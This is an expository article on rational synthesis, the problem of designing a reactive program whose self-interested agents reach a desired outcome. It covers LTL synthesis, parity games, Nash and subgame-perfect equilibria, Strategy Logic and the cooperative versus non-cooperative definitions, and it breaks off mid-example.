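# Rational synthesis: designing a system whose self-interested users reach a chosen outcome

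## Background: synthesis against a hostile environment, up to 2009

Rational synthesis is a problem in theoretical computer science, on the border between formal verification and game theory. It concerns a computer system that interacts endlessly with other parties, called agents, such as the clients of a server or the other machines in a file-sharing network. The designer writes the system's program and controls nothing else. The question is whether the designer can write a program that leads the agents, each pursuing its own goal, to bring about an outcome the designer wants. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig posed this question in *Rational Synthesis* (2009) and asked for an algorithm that either constructs such a program or reports that none exists.

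Rational synthesis modifies an older problem, reactive synthesis, in which the program must succeed whatever the agents do and whatever their goals are. Most of the mathematics of rational synthesis comes from this older problem: games on graphs, temporal logic, and automata that read infinite trees.

### Church's problem

A reactive system, such as a hardware circuit or a communication protocol, keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings and never finishes. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that builds a circuit from a logical description of its desired behaviour, as Finkbeiner recounts in the lecture notes *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*.

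The environment controls a finite set I of input signals, and the system controls a finite set O of output signals. Each signal is on or off at each step, so the possible inputs at one step are the subsets of I (written 2^I), and the possible outputs are the subsets of O (written 2^O). A system is a function f that maps every finite sequence of inputs to an output. A specification is a set of infinite sequences of input-output pairs. The system is correct if every infinite sequence of inputs, paired with the outputs f produces, is in the specification.

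Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. Each client has a request signal, and the arbiter has a grant signal for each client. The specification forbids two grants at once and requires a grant for every request, at the same step or later. A machine with five states can satisfy it by tracking which clients have made requests. A much simpler machine also satisfies it by ignoring the requests and granting the bus to the two clients in alternation.

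Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, describe inputs as universally quantified and outputs as existentially quantified, meaning that suitable outputs must exist for all inputs. However, the system has to choose each output before it sees the later inputs. For example, if the specification is "the output now equals the input at the next step", every infinite sequence of inputs has a matching sequence of outputs, but no system can produce it because it would have to know the next input in advance. Computer scientists therefore distinguish a satisfiable specification, which some sequence fulfils, from a realizable one, which some system fulfils for every sequence of inputs.

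### Synthesis as a two-player game

The logician Robert McNaughton proposed treating Church's problem as an infinite game. In each round, the system picks outputs and the environment picks inputs. The system wins if the infinite sequence they produce satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins, so the game is zero-sum. A correct program is the same thing as a winning strategy for the system, which is a strategy that wins against every strategy of the environment.

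To solve the game, an algorithm needs a finite set of positions. It obtains them by translating the specification into a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that reads the sequence of signals step by step and keeps only the information needed to check it against the specification. Suppose the only requirement is that a grant follows every request. The automaton then needs two states, p when no request is waiting and q when one is. The requirement holds if the automaton is in p infinitely often. From either state, the system chooses whether to grant, then the environment chooses whether to request, and the automaton's transition gives the next state. A system that always grants wins because the game never reaches q.

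J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by this route. Their theorem gives an algorithm that decides which player wins, and the winner always has a strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out. One of the two players always has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. So if no correct program exists, the environment has a single strategy that defeats every program the designer could write. The environment is hostile in the sense that it is modelled as if it were malicious, even if nobody believes it is.

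### Game graphs and objectives

Rational synthesis uses the same kind of game with more players. Player 0 is the system, and players 1 to n are the agents. A game graph is a finite directed graph in which every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, and the players move a token along its edges forever. In a turn-based game, each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the edge the token takes from there. In a concurrent game, all players choose actions simultaneously, and the combination determines the next vertex.

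A play is the infinite sequence of vertices that the token visits, and a history is a non-empty finite prefix of a play. A strategy for a player maps each history to that player's next move (in a turn-based game, only histories that end at one of the player's own vertices matter). A strategy is memoryless if the move depends only on the current vertex. A profile π = (π₀, π₁, …, πₙ) contains one strategy for each player. These games have no randomness, so a profile determines exactly one play from the starting vertex, called its outcome.

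An objective is a set of plays, the ones that count as a win for the player who has it. The literature uses eight classes over and over, and complexity results differ from one to the next:

- **Reachability:** the play visits a target set F at least once.
- **Safety:** the play never leaves a set F of safe vertices.
- **Büchi:** the play visits F infinitely often.
- **Co-Büchi:** the play visits F only finitely often.
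- **Parity:** each vertex has a number, its colour, and the least colour that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some papers use the greatest colour, which changes nothing of substance.)
- **Rabin:** there is a list of pairs of sets (E, F), and for at least one pair the play visits F infinitely often and E only finitely often.
- **Streett:** there is again a list of pairs (E, F), and for every pair, if the play visits F infinitely often then it visits E infinitely often too.
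- **Muller:** there is a list of sets of vertices, and the set of all vertices that the play visits infinitely often is on the list.

Safety and reachability objectives are complements of each other, as are Büchi and co-Büchi, and Rabin and Streett. So in a zero-sum game, if the system has a Rabin objective, the environment has a Streett one. Büchi is the special case of parity with two colours (0 on F and 1 elsewhere), and every class from Büchi to Streett is a special case of Muller.

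### Linear temporal logic

It is awkward to write a specification as a graph with coloured vertices. The early work used a logic with quantifiers over time points and sets of time points. Translating that logic into automata is nonelementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the size of the resulting automaton. The computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

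Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for describing programs, is cheaper and easier to read. A formula describes an infinite run. It combines signals with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with four temporal operators: X φ (φ holds at the next step), F φ (φ holds now or at some later step), G φ (φ holds now and at every later step) and φ U ψ (ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before it). The arbiter's two rules become

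G ¬(grant₁ ∧ grant₂)

G (request₁ → F grant₁)

with a copy of the second rule for client 2. The combination G F p means that p holds infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective.

*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) studies Church's problem with LTL as the specification language, the version that rational synthesis builds on. The designer provides an LTL formula and divides its signals into inputs and outputs. The task is to find a finite-state machine whose every run satisfies the formula, if one exists.

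### Strategies as trees

Michael Rabin gave a second way to solve the problem, besides the game, and it is more useful when there are several players. He wrote a whole strategy as one infinite tree. Suppose the system has a single input signal. The root of the tree is labeled with the output that the system produces before it reads anything. Below the root are two nodes, one for "input off" and one for "input on", each labeled with the system's output in that case. Each of these nodes has two successors, and so on forever. Every node is a finite sequence of inputs, its label is the system's response to that sequence, and every infinite branch is one possible run.

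A tree automaton is a finite machine that accepts some infinite labelled trees and rejects the others. It starts in its initial state at the root. At each node it reads the label and sends a state to each successor, following its transition rules. It accepts the tree if it can choose transitions so that the states along every branch meet a condition such as parity. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the correct strategies by running the deterministic automaton for the specification down all branches at once.

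The specification is then realizable if and only if the tree automaton accepts at least one tree. Checking this is called the emptiness (or nonemptiness) test, and an algorithm does it by solving another finite game. One player, Automaton, picks a label for the current node and a transition that the tree automaton can take from its current state on that label. The other player, Pathfinder, picks which successor to go down to. Automaton wins if the states along the resulting branch meet the acceptance condition. A winning strategy for Automaton defines an accepted tree, from which the designer can read off a program.

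Although this method begins and ends with a game, going through an automaton is useful because an automaton represents a whole set of strategies, and there are standard constructions for intersecting such sets, complementing them or dropping one component of the labels. Fisman and colleagues apply this to strategy profiles. In their tree, each node has a successor for each combination of moves by all the players, and its label lists the move that each player's strategy prescribes there. The one branch that follows the labels all the way down is the outcome of the profile. The other branches record what would happen after a player deviated, which is needed to define an equilibrium.

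### What synthesis costs

Complexity classes group problems by the time or memory that the best algorithm needs, as a function of the length n of the input. Those that matter here form a chain:

PTIME ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXPTIME ⊆ 2EXPTIME ⊆ 3EXPTIME

PTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For a problem in NP, an algorithm can check a certificate for a "yes" answer in polynomial time; coNP is defined the same way for "no" answers. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. EXPTIME allows time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p, and for a problem in NEXPTIME, an algorithm can check a certificate for a "yes" answer within such a time bound. 2EXPTIME allows time 2^(2^p(n)), and 3EXPTIME allows 2^(2^(2^p(n))). A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

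PTIME, EXPTIME, 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME are provably different. Less is known about neighbouring classes in the full chain, and whether PTIME equals NP is still open (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. The upper bound follows from the steps above. A formula of length n becomes a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states. Making that automaton deterministic produces a Rabin automaton with doubly exponentially many states but only exponentially many pairs. The emptiness test takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of pairs, so the total stays doubly exponential. The matching lower bound rules out a general algorithm that runs in single exponential time. The two growth rates are far apart even for small n. When n = 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

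That complexity applies when the input is a formula. Two-player games are far easier to solve when the input is a game graph with the objective marked on it. Finkbeiner gives linear time for safety and quadratic time for Büchi, and swapping the players gives the same bounds for reachability and co-Büchi. Rabin games are NP-complete, so Streett games are coNP-complete. For Muller objectives, the complexity depends on the notation. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the list of sets is written out in full, but it is PSPACE-complete if the list is replaced by a Boolean formula over the vertices.

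Parity games lie in both NP and coNP, and *Lasso Games* (2026) still places them there. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them, but they can be solved in O(n^(log m + 6)) time for n vertices and m colours, which is only slightly worse than polynomial.

### A server that cannot satisfy every client

The demand for success against every environment has a cost of a different kind: it throws out sensible designs. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, ran into this while specifying hardware, and reduced one of their failures to a small example. A client controls the signals *req* and *cancel*, and a server controls *grant*. The specification has two rules:

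G (req → X F grant): a grant follows every request, at the next step or later.

G ((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a step with a cancel or a grant, the next step has no grant.

No server can satisfy both rules, because the client can make a request and then send *cancel* at every step. The second rule then keeps *grant* low forever, so the request is never answered.

But a reasonable server does exist. It grants at the next step exactly when both *cancel* and *grant* are low at the present one, so it obeys the second rule. Whenever the client leaves *cancel* low, a grant occurs at that step or the next, so a client that makes a request and eventually stops cancelling receives a grant. The server fails only with clients that make a request and then cancel for ever, and those clients are blocking their own request. A synthesis algorithm nevertheless reports that the specification is unrealizable.

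The first remedy was to write down what the environment may be trusted to do. The designer adds an assumption, and the algorithm looks for a system that satisfies the formula "assumption → guarantee". Fisman and colleagues note that early work on synthesis had already found the hostile environment too restrictive and had dealt with it in this way. It can even make synthesis cheaper. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study formulas of the form

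(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₖ)

which require that if certain things happen infinitely often on the environment's side, then certain things happen infinitely often in return. Their algorithm needs a number of symbolic steps that is only quadratic in the number of states.

Finding the right assumption is hard. G ¬cancel works for the server, but it forbids the client from ever cancelling, so the resulting server could ignore the signal. G F ¬cancel also works, but it requires the client to lower *cancel* again and again even if it never makes a request. Limiting this requirement to requests gives G (req → F ¬cancel), which fails if the server must produce its output before it reads the input. Suppose the client requests without cancelling at step 0. If the server grants at step 1, the client requests again at step 1 without cancelling, then cancels at every later step. If the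 server does not grant at step 1, the client cancels from step 1 onwards. In both cases the client satisfies the assumption and one request is never granted. Adding a single X, to give G (req → X F ¬cancel), fixes the problem.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the version that fails and the version that works, and that sometimes no unique weakest one exists. Their algorithm computes assumptions from the game graph. It first removes a minimal set of the environment's edges, then requires the environment to be fair about some of the remaining edges, meaning that it must take such an edge infinitely often if it could do so infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of fair edges is NP-hard.

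The implication also has a loophole, since a system satisfies it whenever the assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a server that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that the client requests infinitely often but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The server can meet this specification by never granting anything, because the client then has to stay silent after its first request, which breaks the assumption that it requests infinitely often.

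In the example of the cancelling client, I think the deeper problem is that the assumption restricts behaviour without any reason for the restriction.

 

The client in this example wants the grant, so it has an obvious reason to stop cancelling. If the designer writes down that goal, the assumption may follow from it, and nobody has to guess the exact formula.

### Predicting agents with goals

Once the agents have goals, the game is no longer zero-sum, because one play can satisfy several players or none. Requiring the system to win against every possible behavior is then the wrong standard, and it has to be replaced by a prediction of what the agents will do. Game theory uses equilibria for such predictions, which Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, describes as strategy profiles in which no player has an incentive to deviate. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger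 had already used equilibria in LTL synthesis, for exactly three players and with a special notion, secure equilibrium. Fisman and colleagues instead adapted three standard notions to objectives that a player either achieves (payoff 1) or does not (payoff 0).

A strategy is **dominant** for a player if it does at least as well as any of the player's other strategies, whatever the other players do. When payoffs are win-or-lose, a dominant strategy wins against every combination of the other players' strategies that the player has some strategy to beat. Dominance is a weaker condition than being a winning strategy, since a dominant strategy may lose when every alternative would also lose.

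A profile π is a **Nash equilibrium** if no player gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A player who already wins has nothing to gain, so only the losers need checking. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, define π as a Nash equilibrium if every player who loses in its outcome would still lose after switching to any other strategy.

Suppose two agents simultaneously pick channel A or channel B at every step, and each wins if their choices agree infinitely often. Neither has a dominant strategy, because whatever strategy the first agent adopts, the second might follow one that always picks the other channel. The first agent then loses, although it would have won by doing the opposite of what its strategy prescribes at every step. It is still a Nash equilibrium for both to always pick A, because both win. Nash equilibria exist in every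 turn-based game with objectives from the classes above, but Kupferman and Shenwald point out that a concurrent game with three or more players may have none.

A profile is a **subgame-perfect equilibrium** if it is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the profile never produces. Formally, for every history h, every player i and every alternative strategy for i: if i would win by switching to the alternative from h onwards, then i also wins by keeping to the profile. This excludes Nash equilibria that rely on empty threats, which a player would have no reason to carry out. In the channel game, the profile in which both agents always pick A is subgame-perfect, because however long they have disagreed, both pick A from that point on and both win.

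## The first definition: agents who follow a suggested equilibrium (2009–2010)

Both players in the channel game choose their own strategies, but in rational synthesis the designer chooses the system's strategy. Fisman and colleagues built this difference into their definition, in which the designer first fixes the system's program and the agents then play an equilibrium of the resulting game.

### The definition

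The input consists of LTL formulas φ₀, φ₁, …, φₙ, where φ₀ is the system's objective and φᵢ is agent i's, and a division of the signals into sets X₀, …, Xₙ, one for each player. Any formula may mention any player's signals. At every step, all players set their own signals simultaneously. Since there is no game graph, a history here is the list of all settings so far.

The designer also picks a solution concept: dominant strategies, Nash equilibrium or subgame-perfect equilibrium. The output is a full profile π = (π₀, π₁, …, πₙ) that meets two conditions:

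- The outcome of π satisfies φ₀.
- The strategies (π₁, …, πₙ) are a solution, in the chosen sense, of the game that the agents play among themselves while the system keeps to π₀.

A profile that meets the second condition with Nash equilibrium as the solution concept is called a 0-fixed equilibrium. Later papers call the problem cooperative rational synthesis, because the designer suggests a strategy to each agent and counts on the agent to follow it.

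Ordinary synthesis requires φ₀ to hold on every run the program allows, but this definition requires it to hold on only one run, the outcome of the profile. The other runs matter only because an agent might prefer one and deviate to reach it.

### Tit for tat between two file-sharers

Fisman and colleagues illustrate the definition with a peer-to-peer network of two machines. One machine is the system (player 0), and the other is the only agent (player 1). Each controls two signals, uᵢ ("try to upload") and dᵢ ("try to download"), and a download succeeds only if the other machine uploads at the same step. Each wants to download infinitely often:

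φ₀ = G F (d₀ ∧ u₁)

φ₁ = G F (d₁ ∧ u₀)

Ordinary synthesis fails immediately. A hostile environment keeps u₁ off forever, and φ₀ is then false whatever the system does.

The solution is a program that plays tit for tat. It uploads at step 0, and at every later step k it sets u₀ to the value that u₁ had at step k − 1. Suppose that it also tries to download at every step. The agent then cannot win alone:

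1. If φ₁ holds, there are infinitely many steps at which d₁ and u₀ are both on.
2. At each such step after step 0, the system is copying an upload that the agent made one step earlier. So the agent uploads infinitely often.
3. The system is trying to download at all of those steps, so φ₀ holds as well.

The agent can win, for example by uploading and downloading at every step. The designer suggests this strategy, both players win, and the agent has no reason to deviate.

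The agent could also upload only once every thousand steps. It would still win, and so would the system, because φ₀ requires infinitely many downloads but doesn't limit the wait between them. Fisman and colleagues also extend the definition to payoffs from a finite lattice, a partially ordered set of truth values, which is a step towards finer distinctions.

### Why the system needs no incentive

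The equilibrium condition covers only the agents, because the system runs whatever code its designer wrote. Exempting the system makes no difference for Nash equilibrium, because the outcome already satisfies the system's objective and the system could not gain by deviating. The profile is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of the full game with all n + 1 players.

The exemption matters for dominant strategies. Suppose the agent in the file-sharing example follows the odd strategy of uploading forever if the system does not upload at step 0, and never uploading otherwise. Tit for tat loses against this strategy, while a program that does not upload at step 0 wins. Tit for tat is therefore not a dominant strategy for the system, and a definition that required one would rule out a good program.

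With subgame-perfect equilibrium, the exemption lets the system make threats that a rational player would not carry out. Fisman and colleagues explain such threats with the ultimatum game. Player 1 names a number x between 0 and 1. If player 2 accepts, player 1 receives x and player 2 receives 1 − x. If player 2 rejects, both receive nothing. The strategies in which player 1 always names 1 and player 2 always rejects form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But the threat to reject is empty, because if player 1 named 0.9, player 2 would lose 0.1 by rejecting.

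This reasoning assumes that player 2 makes a fresh decision after hearing the number. If a program plays for player 2 and player 1 knows its code, the program can reject every number above 0.5, and player 1 then does best by naming exactly 0.5. Rejecting would still leave player 2 worse off than accepting, but the program would do it anyway. The system's threats are therefore always credible, and only the agents' threats need checking.

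A designer who fixes π₀ in effect chooses the rules of the agents' game. Fisman and colleagues therefore describe rational synthesis as a variant of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing games in which self-interested players reach a chosen outcome.

### Writing an equilibrium as a formula

An LTL formula describes one run, so it cannot express that an agent would have done no better with another strategy. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman had introduced a suitable language in 2007, called Strategy Logic. As Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, recall, earlier game logics could describe strict competition or strict cooperation but not a Nash equilibrium. Their new idea was to have variables that stand for strategies, and to allow "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) in front of them. If W is an LTL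 formula, W(x₁, x₂) means that W holds in the outcome when player 1 follows x₁ and player 2 follows x₂. The statement that player 1 can force W becomes

∃x₁ ∀x₂ W(x₁, x₂)

To express rational synthesis, let y = (y₀, y₁, …, yₙ) be the suggested profile, and let z₁, …, zₙ be alternative strategies for the agents. Write y[zᵢ] for the profile y with zᵢ in place of yᵢ. The agents' strategies are a Nash equilibrium if the following holds for every agent i from 1 to n:

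∀zᵢ ( φᵢ(y[zᵢ]) → φᵢ(y) )

If agent i would win after a switch to zᵢ, it already wins without switching. For dominant strategies, the other agents may do anything:

∀z₁ … ∀zₙ ( φᵢ(y₀, z₁, …, zᵢ, …, zₙ) → φᵢ(y₀, z₁, …, yᵢ, …, zₙ) )

Both formulas keep y₀ fixed throughout, and neither contains a condition for player 0.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium needs an addition to the logic. Fisman and colleagues show why with a three-player game. Alice moves first and hands the next move to either Charlie or Bob, whose choice ends the game. Charlie can let both himself and Alice win, or only himself. Bob can let both himself and Alice win, or only Charlie. Suppose Alice hands the move to Charlie, who lets only himself win, and Bob's strategy is to let only Charlie win if given the move. This is a Nash equilibrium because Alice loses whichever player she picks, and Bob's strategy doesn't affect the result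 since he never moves. But if Alice did hand the move to Bob, his strategy would make him lose when he could have won.

To exclude this profile, a formula has to ask what Bob would want after a history that the profile never produces. In Strategy Logic as Fisman and colleagues found it, every strategy starts from the initial position, so no formula could refer to such a history. They added history variables. The expression φᵢ(y; h) means that φᵢ holds on the play that begins with the history h, however it came about, and continues with everyone following y. The condition for subgame-perfect equilibrium is then, again for every agent i from 1 to n,

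∀h ∀zᵢ ( φᵢ(y[zᵢ]; h) → φᵢ(y; h) )

The objective applies to the whole play, including the part inside h. If agent i's objective is F p and p has already occurred in h, the agent has already won and cannot gain from anything it does afterwards.

If Sol(y) is the conjunction of the chosen condition over all the agents, the whole synthesis problem is one formula:

∃y₀ ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ ( φ₀(y) ∧ Sol(y) )

The method works for any solution concept that the extended logic can express. Fisman and colleagues also suggest letting the designer add an LTL formula φ₀′ that must hold whatever the agents do, rational or not, which adds the condition ∀z₁ … ∀zₙ φ₀′(y₀, z₁, …, zₙ). For example, a file server might rely on its clients' self-interest for throughput but guarantee the safety of their data however they behave.

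### From the formula to a tree automaton

Fisman and colleagues decide whether the formula is true by translating it into an automaton that reads strategy profiles written as trees. When a formula mentions several strategies for the same player, the label on each node lists the moves of all of them. A history is a finite path from the root, so the labels can record it with one extra mark, which is ⊤ on the nodes of the path and ⊥ everywhere else.

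The construction uses *alternating* parity tree automata. The tree automata in the background section send exactly one state to each successor of a node, but an alternating automaton can send several copies of itself to the same successor, or none. Its transition rules combine the copies with "and", which requires all of them to accept, and "or", which requires only one. Fisman and colleagues build the automaton from the innermost parts of the formula outwards.

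**Single objectives.** For φ(z; h), the automaton checks that the ⊤ marks form one finite path. It goes down this path, and from its end it always moves to the successor that the label prescribes. This traces out the one play that φ(z; h) is about. Along this play, the automaton simulates a word automaton for φ, which has exponentially many states in the length of φ. (The transition rules in the 2009 appendix contain a slip: they run the check for φ down every branch of the tree. Limiting the check to the chosen play fixes this, and the size remains exponential.)

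An alternating automaton handles "and" and "or" directly. For "not", it is enough to swap "and" with "or" in the transition rules and add 1 to every colour, which turns even colours into odd ones.

**There exists a strategy.** For ∃zᵢ, the construction removes zᵢ's moves from the labels, and the automaton picks them as it goes down the tree. Two copies of an alternating automaton can visit the same node and pick different moves there, but a strategy prescribes only one. So the construction first replaces the alternating automaton with a nondeterministic one, which sends only one copy to each successor. That copy's state has to record what all the original copies were doing, so the number of states can grow exponentially.

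Now the cost of the whole formula can be worked out. Let m be the total length of the objectives. It is easiest to start from the opposite of a Nash equilibrium, the statement that some agent i has a profitable deviation:

∃zᵢ ( φᵢ(y[zᵢ]) ∧ ¬φᵢ(y) )

A nondeterministic automaton with 2^O(m) states can check the part in brackets by following two plays, one with the deviation and one without. This automaton already sends only one state to each successor, so the step for ∃zᵢ does not enlarge it. Negating the result gives an alternating automaton, still with 2^O(m) states, that accepts a profile if agent i has no profitable deviation. Combining these automata for all the agents and adding the check of φ₀ keeps the number of states at 2^O(m).

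The outer quantifiers ∃y₀ … ∃yₙ remain. The automaton is now truly alternating, because it has to follow every possible deviation at once. Converting it to a nondeterministic automaton produces 2^(2^O(m)) states. There are at most exponentially many colours, so the whole procedure, including the emptiness test, stays doubly exponential, as in ordinary LTL synthesis. An accepted tree contains the system's program and a strategy for each agent.

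For subgame-perfect equilibrium, the quantifier ∀h stands next to ∀zᵢ, so the automaton picks the history and the deviation in the same step. Dominant strategies only add more universal quantifiers. All three formulas have a block of existential quantifiers followed by a block of universal ones, which is one alternation. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2010), in *Strategy logic*, show that formulas with one alternation can express the existence of Nash equilibria and can be decided in at most doubly exponential time in their length.

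Each further alternation requires another conversion from alternating to nondeterministic automata, which may add another exponential. Fisman and colleagues prove that with d alternations, the complexity is at most a tower of d + 1 exponentials. No tower of fixed height bounds the complexity for Strategy Logic as a whole. Chatterjee and colleagues note in their 2026 retrospective that later work proved a matching lower bound.

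### Does rational synthesis cost the same as ordinary synthesis?

Fisman and colleagues conclude that rational synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for all three solution concepts, like ordinary LTL synthesis. The construction above gives the upper bound. They justify the lower bound in one sentence of the 2009 version, by reducing synthesis against a hostile environment to rational synthesis against an agent whose objective is "true". The version they published in 2010 repeats the theorem but omits the proof.

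The reduction does not work for this definition. An agent with the objective "true" wins on every run, so it never gains by deviating, and every profile is an equilibrium. The designer can therefore suggest any behaviour that helps satisfy φ₀, such as uploading if φ₀ requires the agent to upload. A solution exists whenever some run satisfies φ₀, so the problem becomes LTL satisfiability, which needs only polynomial space.

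Kupferman and Shenwald describe the reduction that does work, and remark that replacing either objective with "true" or "false" "does not do the trick". They give the agent the objective ¬φ₀:

- Suppose (π₀, π₁) is a solution. The outcome satisfies φ₀, so the agent loses, and because the profile is an equilibrium, the agent would also lose with every other strategy. Hence φ₀ holds on every run that π₀ allows, and π₀ solves the ordinary synthesis problem.
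- Suppose π₀ solves the ordinary synthesis problem. Then the agent loses whatever it does, and π₀ together with any strategy for the agent is a Nash equilibrium that satisfies φ₀.

With only one agent, dominant strategies and Nash equilibria are the same. The argument also extends to subgame-perfect equilibrium if the agent's strategy wins after every history from which winning is still possible. So the theorem is correct, although its original proof is not. An agent with the objective "true" does give the lower bound for the later definition, which requires the system to succeed in every equilibrium.

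The claim of equal complexity is coarse, though, because it concerns the worst case, measured in the combined length of all the objectives. The translation of LTL into deterministic automata is doubly exponential, which can hide any smaller increase from reasoning about equilibria. When Kupferman and Shenwald measured the complexity in each objective separately, they found that it was only singly exponential in the length of the system's objective.

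The two problems also differ in which inputs have a solution. Some specifications that a program can meet in a hostile environment have no solution when the agents are rational. Suppose agent 1 wins if its signal equals agent 2's at step 0, and agent 2 wins if the signals differ. One of them always loses, and the loser could have won by flipping its own signal. The agents therefore have no Nash equilibrium whatever the system does, so rational synthesis has no solution even when φ₀ is "true" and every program would satisfy it.

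If strategies could be random, both agents could toss a coin, and neither could improve its chances by deviating. Chatterjee and colleagues regard this need for randomness as a general weakness of combining deterministic strategies with simultaneous moves, and cite stone-paper-scissors as the simplest case. But allowing random strategies makes the existence of equilibria in concurrent games undecidable.

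### Will the agents follow the suggestion?

The definition assumes that agents adopt the strategies suggested to them whenever they cannot gain by deviating. Fisman and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a standard protocol from a recognised authority such as the IEEE, the engineers' organisation. A programmer who implements a standard usually expects the program to interact with others that implement it too. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium, the programmer has no incentive to write anything else.

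This is a good defence when the agents mainly need to coordinate. Suppose the channel game also has a system that wins if both agents choose channel A infinitely often, and the designer suggests that both always choose A. They could also reach an equilibrium where both always choose B, and the system would then lose. But an agent who expects the other to follow the published suggestion has a good reason to follow it too.

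Fisman and colleagues acknowledge that this stability depends on everyone else complying. If one agent departs from a Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium guarantees the others nothing. Dominant strategies would avoid this problem, but players often have none, as in Alice's case.

The defence is much weaker for agents who lose. An agent who cannot win gains nothing by deviating or by complying, but the definition still assumes that it will comply. The file-sharing problem therefore has a strange solution. The system never uploads and always tries to download, and it suggests that the agent upload at every step. The agent can never download anything, so it loses whatever it does, and uploading forever is one of its best responses. The outcome satisfies φ₀, and the profile is a solution under all three concepts. A synthesis algorithm could return this program instead of tit for tat, although no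 real file-sharer would have a reason to follow the suggestion.

The designer can exclude this solution by replacing φ₀ with φ₀ ∧ φ₁, so that the agent has to win as well. Tit for tat still satisfies the new objective. However, this remedy works only if the system and all the agents can win together, and it does not help in the channel game, where the agents also win on channel B.

Kupferman and colleagues judged the assumption "too optimistic" for many settings. Even a rational agent may choose a different strategy that serves it equally well, and sometimes the designer cannot communicate a suggestion to the agents.

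## The second definition: agents who may play any equilibrium (2014–2016)

Kupferman and colleagues removed the suggestion from the problem to avoid relying on the agents following it. The input stays the same, but the designer now outputs only the system's strategy π₀. This strategy is a solution if every 0-fixed equilibrium that contains it has an outcome satisfying φ₀.

Kupferman and colleagues first presented this problem in 2014, describing the agents as "rational but not cooperative". Their 2016 journal version calls the problem strong rational synthesis, and most later papers call it non-cooperative rational synthesis.

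The new definition rules out the strange program for the two file-sharers, in which the system never uploads and suggests that the agent upload forever. The agent loses against this program whatever it does, so never uploading is also a best response, and if the agent does that, the system loses too. Tit for tat satisfies the definition because the agent can win against it and therefore wins in every equilibrium. To win, the agent must upload infinitely often, so the system wins too.

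### Moving the quantifiers

As before, let y = (y₀, …, yₙ) be a profile, and let Sol(y) express that the agents' strategies are a solution while the system keeps to y₀. The cooperative problem is

∃y₀ ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ ( Sol(y) ∧ φ₀(y) )

and the non-cooperative one is

∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ( Sol(y) → φ₀(y) )

The formula for ordinary synthesis would be ∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ φ₀(y). The non-cooperative formula adds only the condition Sol(y), so φ₀ need not hold when the agents act in ways that rational agents would not. A program that works in a hostile environment therefore also solves the non-cooperative problem. Any program that solves the non-cooperative problem also solves the cooperative one if at least one equilibrium exists, because the designer can suggest any of them.

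For Nash equilibrium, Sol(y) contains a ∀ over the agents' alternative strategies, so the cooperative formula has one alternation, from ∃ to ∀. In the non-cooperative formula, Sol(y) stands to the left of an implication, which negates it and turns its ∀ into ∃:

∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ( φ₀(y) or, for some agent i, ∃zᵢ ( φᵢ(y[zᵢ]) ∧ ¬φᵢ(y) ) )

Suppose the designer publishes a program and a sceptic answers with strategies for all the agents. The designer must then show either that the system wins or that some agent would gain by deviating. This gives the quantifier pattern ∃∀∃, which has two alternations instead of one. Kupferman and colleagues overlooked the extra alternation when they derived their complexity bound, a bound that later work had to correct.

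Their formula for subgame-perfect equilibrium also differs from the first definition. They avoid history variables by placing the equilibrium condition under the temporal operator G, so it must hold at every position the agents could reach. But the formula then evaluates each objective from the current position onwards, so an agent that wants F p is treated as if it still needed p after p has occurred. The difference disappears for objectives such as G F p, which don't depend on any finite part of the play.

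### Agents who can win in two ways

Kupferman and colleagues separate the two problems with a small example that uses dominant strategies. The system controls the signal t, agent 1 controls p and q, and agent 2 controls r and s. The objectives are

φ₀ = F p ∧ F r ∧ F t

φ₁ = F p ∨ F q

φ₂ = F r ∨ F s

The cooperative problem is easy to solve. The system turns on t at some point, and the designer suggests that agent 1 turn on p and agent 2 turn on r. Both suggested strategies are dominant because they win no matter what the other players do.

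However, agent 1 also wins if it turns on q and never p, and agent 2 wins if it turns on s and never r. These strategies are dominant too, and φ₀ is then false. The system can't prevent this, because it controls only t and neither agent's goal depends on t. So the non-cooperative problem has no solution.

The answer is the same for Nash equilibrium. Each agent can win on its own, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which both agents win, and these include the profile with q and s.

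### A file server that threatens to break its own rule

Their example for Nash equilibrium is a file-sharing network with a server and two agents. Agent 1 controls u₁ ("upload") and agent 2 controls u₂. The server controls d₁ and d₂, which allow agent 1 and agent 2 to download. The objectives are

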